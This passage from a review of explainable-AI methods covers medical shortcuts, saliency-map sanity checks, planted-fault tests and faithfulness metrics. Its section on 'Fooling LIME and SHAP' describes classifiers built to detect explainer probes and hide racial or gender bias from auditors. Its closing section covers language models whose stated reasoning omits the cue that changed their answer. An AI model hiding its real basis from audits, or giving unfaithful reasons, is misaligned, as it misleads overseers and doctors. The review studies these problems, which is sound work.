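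Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA²M, an additive model with terms for pairs of features, to one of the project's datasets. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 findings for each. The model reached an area under the curve of 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. All 56 of its terms could be inspected, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

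The model predicts a patient's log odds of dying, which is the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. It starts from about −2.2, a risk of 10%, and each term adds a score. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5, so that an otherwise average patient with asthma has a predicted risk of about 6%. Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma term to zero, which returns the patient's risk to 10%, or having doctors redraw it. If the redrawn term adds 0.5, the risk becomes about 15%. Both repairs leave the model's other terms unchanged. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall.

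Caruana and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the edited model. Its measured accuracy might well be lower, because asthma patients in the test data had also survived thanks to intensive care, so the repair would count as a mistake in the usual test. A fair test would need asthma patients who had not received this care, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting such data would be unethical, so the size of the corrected score rests on medical judgement.

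The asthma term is a fault only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it informs treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without that care.

The researchers found more problems in the model's other terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients receive earlier or more intensive care too. The curve for heart rate had an odd flat stretch, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal rate as zero, as if it had not been measured. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would have to make a prediction from a value that never appeared in its training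 data.

### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the data source

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned. For their first dataset, as was common, they took positive and negative images from different places. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A network could therefore score well by recognising the source of an image. The second dataset came from hospitals in one Spanish region, which the researchers expected to reduce this risk.

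Networks trained on either dataset achieved an area under the curve above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Guessing would give 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in them.

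To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the side markers and the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

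The researchers then tested the suspected shortcuts by swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50% (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). In the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and few or none had as large an effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the model's output.

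These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to a marker but not how much of their overall performance depended on markers.

DeGrave and colleagues did not present a repaired network. One popular type of correction trains a network to ignore where an image came from, but it can't work on data like their first dataset, in which all positive images come from one source and all negative ones from another. A network that ignored the source would also have to ignore the disease. The researchers instead recommend better data, along with labels for the severity of the visible signs. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they add that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative cases, and Janizek says that changing the network's design had little effect, whereas better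 data had a "very sizable impact".

The harm to patients was probably small. The researchers' department at the University of Washington quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests (Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

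### Grouping heatmaps to find unexpected cues

Someone has to look at many saliency maps to notice a shortcut that affects only some images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues automated part of this work in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he couldn't see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

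Researchers compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The neural network's heatmaps, produced by layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the horse and rider. Many of the older model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

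Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The photographs had been public for years, but nobody had reported that a model could use the tag to identify horse pictures.

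Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes a heatmap for every image of a class and measures how similar the heatmaps are. It then applies spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix of these similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the heatmaps fall into clearly separate groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. SpRAy revealed four ways the older model recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide ones.

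SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of any that were not square. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the problem.

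A pathology laboratory could also use SpRAy to look for scanner traces in tissue images. SpRAy groups images whether or not the model classified them correctly, so it can reveal shortcuts, which usually produce correct answers on the test data. But it can't determine whether a group reflects a fault. In the same study, a network playing a pinball video game scored endlessly by nudging the table, without using the flippers. That strategy is valid in the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the game after a few strong nudges.

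### Grouping the errors of driver-monitoring networks

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to errors developers already know about. They worked with IEE, a car sensor supplier that was developing networks to detect where a driver is looking and whether the driver is drowsy. European carmakers and their suppliers follow safety standards that require them to identify situations where a system might be unsafe. These situations are hard to identify from a list of several thousand misclassified images.

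The researchers' tool, HUDD, works as follows:

1. Collect the test images that the network gets wrong.
2. Compute a heatmap for each over the neurons of an inner layer, where the position of objects and the background matter less than in the pixels.
3. Measure the distance between every two heatmaps and merge the closest into groups.
4. Show engineers a few images from each group, so that they can identify a common cause.
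5. Select new, unlabelled images whose heatmaps resemble those in a group, have people label them, and retrain the network on the old and new images together.

The gaze network made 5,371 errors on 132,630 test images. HUDD sorted them into 16 groups, so an engineer who looks at five images from each group examines only 80. In some groups the eyelid nearly covered the pupil, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. One group contained eyes looking straight ahead, which the network could not classify correctly because its developers had defined eight directions and left out the centre. Retraining with the same eight outputs would not have fixed this, so the developers had to add a ninth.

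To check whether the groups corresponded to real causes, Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images, for which they knew the exact gaze angle, eyelid opening and head position. Beforehand, they listed the values likely to cause errors. By their criteria, 13 of 15 groups for gaze, 15 of 17 for head position and 8 of 14 for open or closed eyes matched a listed cause. They then looked at the remaining groups and found other explanations, such as visible white teeth, which had not appeared in the training images. These later explanations are weaker evidence, since almost any set of faces has something in common.

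This is the only case with figures from before and after the repair. The last column shows the better of two comparison methods, which used the same number of newly labelled images but chose them without heatmaps.

| Task | Accuracy before | After, images chosen by heatmap | After, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
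| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

Most of the improvement came from additional training data. For facial landmarks, accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with HUDD and by 28.8 without it. Across the six networks, choosing images by heatmap added between 0.3 and 2.1 points. This gain may be slightly overstated, because HUDD selects new images that resemble errors on the test set, and the accuracy figures seem to come from the same set. The stronger argument for HUDD is that it exposed the missing output for eyes looking straight ahead, which no one could have found from an accuracy figure.

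### Four ways to correct a model

Once researchers have confirmed a shortcut, they can change the training data, restrict the model's inputs, edit the model, or penalise reliance on the shortcut. The available options depend on the model and on whether better data exist.

Changing the data removes the correlation that the model learned as a shortcut. Suppose a collection contains equally many melanomas and moles, with surgical ink on half the melanomas and a tenth of the moles. An inked lesion is then five times as likely to be a melanoma as a mole. If the developer adds inked moles until half the moles have ink, while keeping the two classes balanced, ink no longer helps predict the diagnosis. This works only for a feature that somebody has noticed and can record.

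Hiding the irrelevant part of an image is quicker but less reliable. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to cut out the lungs and another to classify them. The heatmaps then matched areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19. This made the repair look more successful than it was, because the results still showed signs of bias from the image collections. Differences in contrast or processing can affect the lungs as well as the margins, and a heatmap centred on the lungs doesn't reveal these differences.

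Developers can edit a readable model directly, as with the asthma term. A neural network has no single term to edit, but its developer can add a penalty during training:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (heatmap values inside the marked area)²

Suppose one version of a skin-cancer network has a prediction error of 0.20 and a penalty sum of 0.25 because it relies on ink. Another ignores ink and has an error of 0.24. With λ at 1, the totals are 0.45 and 0.24, so training favours the version that ignores ink. With λ at 0.1, they are 0.225 and 0.24, so training favours the version that relies on it. A very high λ could make the network ignore real signs of disease under the ink. The penalty acts on the heatmap, so if the heatmap is unfaithful, a network might learn to keep it blank while still using the ink.

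Some shortcuts, such as the colour of a tissue stain, cover the whole image and can't be marked off. For these, developers can work with the network's internal activity. They find the direction v for the unwanted feature, as in a concept-based explanation, and remove what lies along it. If h is the activity for one image, v has length 1, and m is the average of v·h over clean images, a simple correction is:

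h′ = h − (v·h − m) v

The correction makes the network's activity along v resemble that of a clean image and leaves it unchanged in all other directions. But if most inked images in the collection also show melanomas, the "ink" direction may partly represent melanoma, and removing it would make the network worse at finding cancer.

### The Reveal to Revise cycle

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) combines these techniques into a repeated procedure. Applied to the skin-cancer network, it would run like this:

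1. **Find the fault.** Developers group heatmaps with SpRAy, or look at images that show which concepts the network responds to. One group turns out to depend on surgical ink.
2. **Label and locate it.** They label the photographs with ink, compute the direction that represents ink inside the network, and use this to produce a mask over the ink in each photograph.
3. **Correct the network.** They retrain it with a penalty on the masked areas, or correct its internal activity along the ink direction.
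4. **Test it again.** They add ink to test photographs, measure the network's accuracy on them, and check how much of each heatmap still falls on the ink.

The developers then return to the first step and repeat the process until they find no more faults. The fourth step is a safeguard because testing on inked photographs would expose a network that had only learned to keep its heatmap blank. The stopping rule is weaker because a network can pass with faults that neither the grouping nor the concept images can reveal.

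The second step depends on accurate labels, but checking many thousands of medical images for ink, rulers or plasters is tedious. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the first two steps to reduce this work. Developers first find a small set of affected images by examining either the model or the data, and use them to compute the direction for the fault. They then score each image labelled as clean by how far the model's activity for that image lies along the direction. High scores point to affected images that the first search missed, such as photographs with a faint trace of ink. The developers add these images to the set, recompute the direction, and use it to locate the fault within each image.

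Correcting internal activity could be particularly useful for large pretrained vision models, because many classifiers share one network that few hospitals could afford to retrain. In principle, a hospital could remove a direction that encodes the medical centre from the summaries a pathology foundation model produces, without changing the model. However, the traces of the centre in these models are strong. They may lie along many directions and may overlap with real differences between the patients of different centres. After removing one direction, a developer would have to check whether a classifier could still identify the centre from what remained.

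### Whether data from another hospital would have revealed the faults

Testing a model on data from another hospital is simpler than analysing heatmaps, and for the COVID-19 classifiers it revealed a problem before any explanation did. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports the same for three published models, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVIDNet. All had an area under the curve above 0.93 on test images from a widely used public collection. Their performance dropped steeply on outside images, and on images from a hospital they could not tell the classes apart. Heatmaps commonly centred on bones and soft tissue instead of the lungs, even for a correct diagnosis to which the model gave a probability of 94%. A hospital could have rejected all three models on the test results alone, but the heatmaps showed a likely cause, which a developer needs to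 know to improve the data.

An outside test can also miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed front to back or back to front, almost as well in the other dataset as in their own. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier that uses sex will appear to have learned something about the disease. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets. The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, so even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 overstate how well the networks detect the disease.

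Testing the model at other hospitals would probably not have revealed the asthma pattern, since they presumably also treat such patients promptly. A developer could have found it without an explanation by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. With 46 features, she could have tried them all. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The same method would give her thousands of results for that model, and she would need medical knowledge to recognise which were wrong. Reading the model has the same limitation. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't carefully examine so many terms and suggest sorting them by importance, but this could leave a term that endangers a few patients far down the list.

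### Missed faults and false alarms

Researchers publish a case because they found a fault, so the number of published cases can't show how often a search for faults succeeds. Developers who study heatmaps and find nothing rarely write a paper about it, and nobody knows whether their models were sound or they missed a fault.

Some of the faults in these cases were missed at first. Researchers on the 1990s project recognised the asthma problem but not the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which Caruana and colleagues noticed two decades later. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the aeroplane padding until they grouped the heatmaps. Janizek, quoted by the Allen School, says that a COVID-19 classifier may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many. A radiologist who sees one heatmap at a time would struggle to notice them.

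False alarms are harder to find in case reports, because researchers seldom describe suspicions that proved unfounded. Some suspicions about the pneumonia model remain unresolved. Its predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an accident of the data. If a developer smoothed out a jump that reflected a real danger, the model would underestimate the risk for those patients. The suspected effect of treatment on patients with chest pain is also unconfirmed, and if the model's chest pain term is valid, deleting it would make the model worse.

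Counting the errors that an explanation misses and the correct outputs that it wrongly flags requires a large set of decisions with known answers, not only those where someone suspects a fault. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses such a set to study individual errors. Researchers trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them to images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per classifier. For each decision, they recorded how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest region. They also recorded how close the output was to the decision threshold and how much it changed when they slightly altered the image, neither of which requires a heatmap. Because every decision has a reference label, researchers can count the heatmap's misses and false alarms and compare them with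 those of the two simpler signals.

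## Tests in which the fault is known in advance

A reference label gives the correct diagnosis for an X-ray, but not what the classifier relied on. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation identifies the real cause of an output therefore often build a model whose cause they have chosen themselves. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a feature with no valid bearing on the decision, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and add it to the training images of one class.
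2. Train one model on these images and a second model on the unaltered ones.
3. Add the tag to new images to confirm that it changes the first model's answers but not the second's.
4. Explain outputs of both models and check where the explanations point.

The second model is needed because a method that highlights every tag would find every fault of this kind but also raise false alarms about sound models. With both models, researchers can count misses and false alarms, which they can't do from case reports. Planted faults are usually simpler than natural ones. For example, a tag on every image of one class is easier to find than surgical ink on some of the melanomas. A method may therefore pass such a test and still fail in a hospital, though one that fails the test is unlikely to do better there.

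### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input. After each step they computed a new heatmap and compared it with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. A heatmap that stays the same in either test can't depend on what the network has learned.

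Gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient map but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its picture barely changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this picture by Grad-CAM's coarser heatmap to add detail, also failed. An engineer using either of the failed methods to look for a fault in the weights would have seen much the same image whether or not the fault was there.

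The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a network. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so a developer who judges heatmaps by eye could easily accept one that contains no information about the network.

With Integrated Gradients, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But randomising the top layers was almost enough to scramble the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer. Someone looking at the picture might not have noticed how much the numbers had changed.

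*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that these results depend on the images and the task. Its test images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both produced different maps for a random network. One likely reason the earlier results differed is that a photograph with a single main object gives every method the same obvious thing to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified, including DeepLift, respond to random weights.

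Researchers still use the weight test as a standard check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It is best used to reject a method for a given task, because a heatmap can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to faults that developers encounter in practice. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

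| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | They put all birds on a sky background and all dogs on a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | They swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | An image's heatmap looked similar whether its label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | They reset the layers of a trained network, starting at the top | Guided backpropagation, one form of LRP and several related methods did not respond to the upper layers |
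| Unfamiliar input | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images, such as digits | The heatmaps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

The shortcut was certainly present, because the network "correctly" classified 97% of backgrounds with no bird or dog in them. The researchers compared each heatmap with two answer keys using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One key marked the whole background and nothing else. The other weighted the background by the heatmap that the same method produced for that background without an animal.

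Some methods' scores depended heavily on which key was used. VarGrad, which measures how much a gradient map varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the second key, the highest of the 15 methods, but only 0.075 on the first. Scores on the second key depend partly on how consistent a method is with itself, and VarGrad probably marked a few spots in the background very consistently and left the rest blank. Apart from VarGrad and a closely related method, all the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first key, so the general finding that these methods detect an obvious shortcut holds.

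The result for wrong labels is more worrying for medicine, where an incorrect biopsy report can put a wrong label into the training data. The similarity between an image's heatmaps under the correct and incorrect labels ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The heatmaps may be this similar because a network that has memorised a picture of a dog as a bird can still rely on the part of the image showing the dog. A heatmap shows only which part of the image the network used, so it can't reveal that the label is wrong.

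For unfamiliar inputs, most of the heatmaps that looked alike ranked the pixels in completely different orders. Software could use this difference as a warning, but a person comparing pictures would tend to miss it. In an accompanying experiment, 54 people judged the networks mainly by their answers and made little use of the heatmaps.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In the bird test, the researchers knew to look at the background, but a hospital engineer checking a new classifier has no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not suspect it. They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag,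 a striped pattern or a slight background blur to the images in one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

They first measured how much each network relied on the planted feature. They took untagged images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how many switched to the tagged class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted feature and class.

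When the images contained the tag, heatmaps of the faulty networks pointed to it, but so did many heatmaps of normal networks that ignored the tag. The table shows how similar each method's heatmaps are to an ideal one that marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Task | Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
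|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient map | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient map | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal picture slightly better when the network ignored the tag. An engineer seeing such a map might discard a sound network or spend weeks removing a fault that wasn't there. Part of the similarity may come from the blank areas that any two sparse heatmaps share, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either number alone. That difference is small for most of these comparisons. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave results similar to the plain gradient map's.

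The researchers then simulated an engineer who has only images without the tag. They compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks on such images and concluded that the methods do not reveal the fault. Their results leave some doubt about this, because the similarity for gradient maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But the engineer has no normal network to compare hers with, and even if she had one, a heatmap of an untagged hand could not highlight the tag.

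None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even on images that contained it. Many medical shortcuts, such as the traces left by a scanner or tissue stain, resemble a blur more than a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, concept-based explanations, detected the tag and the stripes when these were on the list of concepts, and raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. They missed the blur even when it was on the list. When the list contained only medical concepts, the faulty and normal networks looked statistically alike. The second method ranks the training images by their influence on an output. With a faulty network, more of the top-ranked images contained the planted feature, but an engineer would have to choose a suitable test image and know what to look for. The researchers also showed the explanations to 200 people, and those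 not warned of a shortcut did not clearly reject the faulty networks.

To confirm a suspected, visible shortcut, a developer should take images that contain it and explain the model's output for the class it is linked to. DeGrave and colleagues could do this with the side markers on chest X-rays once they had noticed them, but the method gives little help in noticing a shortcut.

### Partial shortcuts and automatic audits

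*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for all kinds of explanation, so that researchers can compare heatmaps with concepts or influential training images on the same scale. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical test may separate the explanations of faulty and sound models even when a person looking at them sees nothing wrong. Researchers can use such a test to rank explanation methods, but a hospital with a single model of unknown quality cannot run it.

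Most natural shortcuts are also weaker than the planted tag. *Hide and Seek* (2026) therefore varies the strength of the fault. It gives each class of images a block of a particular colour in a fixed position, adds the block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each level. As the share rises, the classifier can rely more on colour alone, and it becomes less accurate on images without the block. A faithful method should reduce the weight it gives to the real contents of the image at the same rate, so the study calculates the correlation between that weight and the accuracy. This is more demanding than testing a single extreme case, because a method has to show how much the classifier relies on the shortcut as well as whether it does.

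Another recent approach automates the first search for shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, objects that most studies of heatmaps examine one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. It introduces OSCAR, a program that uses the attributions of many images to identify regions that may contain a shortcut. OSCAR works with any model or attribution method. Like SpRAy's grouping of heatmaps, it gives a developer candidates that she still has to test by changing the images. Faults in the attributions also affect its results, so the false alarms in the hand and knee X-rays remain a concern.

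### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

All these faults represent accidents, but a company that sells a biased model has a motive to hide the bias from customers and regulators. In their bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a misleading explanation for an unchanged classifier. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) instead altered the classifier and used the ordinary versions of LIME and SHAP.

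LIME and SHAP both run a model on many altered copies of a record. Slack and colleagues showed that these copies differ clearly from real records, so a model can treat the two differently. They started with classifiers that based every decision on race or gender alone, then built disguised versions that looked harmless in the explanations. They used data on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 American communities with high or low rates of violent crime, and 1,000 German loan applicants.

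| Data | Only feature used | Cases in which LIME no longer ranked it first | Cases in which SHAP no longer ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | Racial composition | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

Before the disguise, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one defendant and every other feature a weight of zero. After the disguise, it gave race a weight of zero and an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.42. Changing LIME's settings did not help.

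The disguise worked less well against SHAP, because SHAP's values have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread some of the credit over several features. The disguised versions built against LIME made exactly the same decisions as the original classifiers, but those built against SHAP matched them in only 75% of cases for communities, 80% for loan applicants and 91% for defendants. A disguise built against LIME did not work against SHAP, so an assessor who runs both has a better chance of noticing a problem.

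Counting decisions by race would have exposed the classifier immediately, because it rated every African American defendant as high risk and no one else. Real discrimination is rarely so complete, and a moderate difference between groups may be hard to interpret without knowing which features the model uses. Still, the example shows why an assessor should check a model's decisions on real cases before asking for an explanation.

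The weakness also affects models that weren't designed to deceive, which may behave erratically on unrealistic copies. Methods other than these two can also be manipulated. Slack and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered an image's saliency map at will by making tiny changes to the image that people couldn't see.

Researchers have since proposed defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025), but the original tools remain in use. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in 2024. Those who used SHAP knew of this criticism and doubted the method's reliability, but chose it because it is free and easy to use.

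### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Developers can't rebuild every model with a planted fault, so they also need a measure of faithfulness that works without a known answer. The most common is pixel flipping, in which a program deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and records how far the output falls. If the output depends on those features, it should fall quickly.

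*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) developed this idea for heatmaps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the resulting score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In simplified notation, it is:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked regions) ], for k = 0 to L

In the original experiments, a region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and deleting it meant filling it with random values. The researchers averaged the result over different random fillings and then over many images.

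In the deterioration model from the earlier sections, a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate has a risk of 0.60. If an explanation ranks blood pressure first, the total fall in risk is 0 before any finding is removed, 0.40 after blood pressure is removed and 0.50 after both are removed, for an AOPC of 0.30. If it ranks lactate first, the falls are 0, 0.30 and 0.50, for an AOPC of about 0.27. The first ranking is therefore more faithful by this measure.

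One variant of the test deletes the lowest-ranked regions first, which should leave the output almost unchanged. The score is the gap between the two curves. Other variants delete words from a text, or start with an empty image and add the most important pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats all these as variations of pixel flipping and argues that they share its flaws.

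The main flaw is that deletion produces inputs the model has never seen. Suppose a skin-cancer network's score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when a program fills part of the lesion with random pixels. The network may have lost the evidence for melanoma, or it may be reacting to a patch of coloured noise, which occurs in no real photograph. The same problem arises in a table if the program deletes a patient's low blood pressure but leaves the nurse's tick beside it. The 2015 work acknowledged this problem and described the gap between the curves as a joint measure of the heatmap, the classifier and the way of deleting, so a small gap does not show which of the three is at fault.

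One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that inputs with deletions resemble the data it was trained on. But the score then measures a new model. If the original relied on blood pressure, the new one can use the tick box instead and be just as accurate, which would make a correct explanation of the original look wrong.

### Why comparisons of explanation methods conflict

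The three comparisons that Wiggerthale and Reich cite favour different methods, but they need not contradict one another, because the researchers measured different things. The study of hormonal diseases favoured SHAP after comparing it with LIME for stability, generalisability and concordance in two cases. The study of hijacked devices favoured DeepLift after scoring it against LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps for faithfulness, consistency and complexity.

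Stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness. In the 2018 tests, the heatmaps of guided backpropagation changed little even when the network's learned weights were randomized. A simple explanation is easier to read, but it can leave out something important. A doctor choosing a method for hormonal diseases would need to know whether it points to what the model used, which can't be judged from a high stability score.

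Even two measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Take a simplified formula for the risk of deterioration:

risk = 0.10 + 0.30 × low blood pressure + 0.20 × high lactate

One test sets a finding to "absent" and measures how much the predicted risk falls. For a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, the risk falls by 0.30 without the low blood pressure and by 0.20 without the high lactate, so an explanation that ranks blood pressure first scores higher. Another test replaces a finding with the ward's average. If 80% of the patients on the ward have low blood pressure and 10% have high lactate, the risk falls by 0.06 for blood pressure and by 0.18 for lactate, so an explanation that ranks lactate first scores higher. SHAP values calculated with the ward as their baseline are also exactly 0.06 and 0.18, so the second test favours this version of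 SHAP because both use the same baseline.

Differences in data and models also make attribution methods harder to compare, as does the choice of deletion procedure in image tests. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues (2020) in which such tests ranked methods inconsistently. Sarpong and Commey report low agreement between attribution methods, and a developer can't resolve a conflict between two explanations simply by measuring which is more faithful, because the answer may depend on the measure.

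*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies from industry and medicine, also finds no single best method. Methods that use a network's gradients or internal signals are fast enough for a production line but locate defects only roughly. Methods that alter the input many times, such as SHAP and LIME, give finer detail but require more computation and are less robust. The review recommends choosing a method based on the data, the time available and the kind of explanation users need.

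Researchers can use planted faults to test the measures of faithfulness themselves. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes "trend tests" of faithfulness and checks them on a model with a known shortcut. A smoothed variant of Integrated Gradients did better than the plain version in the trend tests, and its heatmaps also matched the planted shortcut more closely. This is only one check, but it goes further than checking whether two measures agree with each other. On a small scale, a hospital could plant a tag in its own training images, see which explanation method finds it, and prefer that method for its real model.

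### Reasons stated by language models

Language models can produce reasons in words, often as a chain of thought, which is reasoning generated before the answer. Such text is easier to read than a heatmap, and a doctor may take it for a record of how the model reached its conclusion. To test whether it is one, researchers ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to one of the answers, and check whether the stated reasons mention the cue.

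Suppose a doctor asks a model a multiple-choice question about a patient with chest pain, and it answers "blood clot in the lung". When the doctor adds that a colleague suspects a heart attack, the model answers "heart attack" instead. If its reasoning discusses only the symptoms and test results, it leaves out the remark that changed the answer. The doctor might then mistake the answer for independent support for the colleague's opinion.

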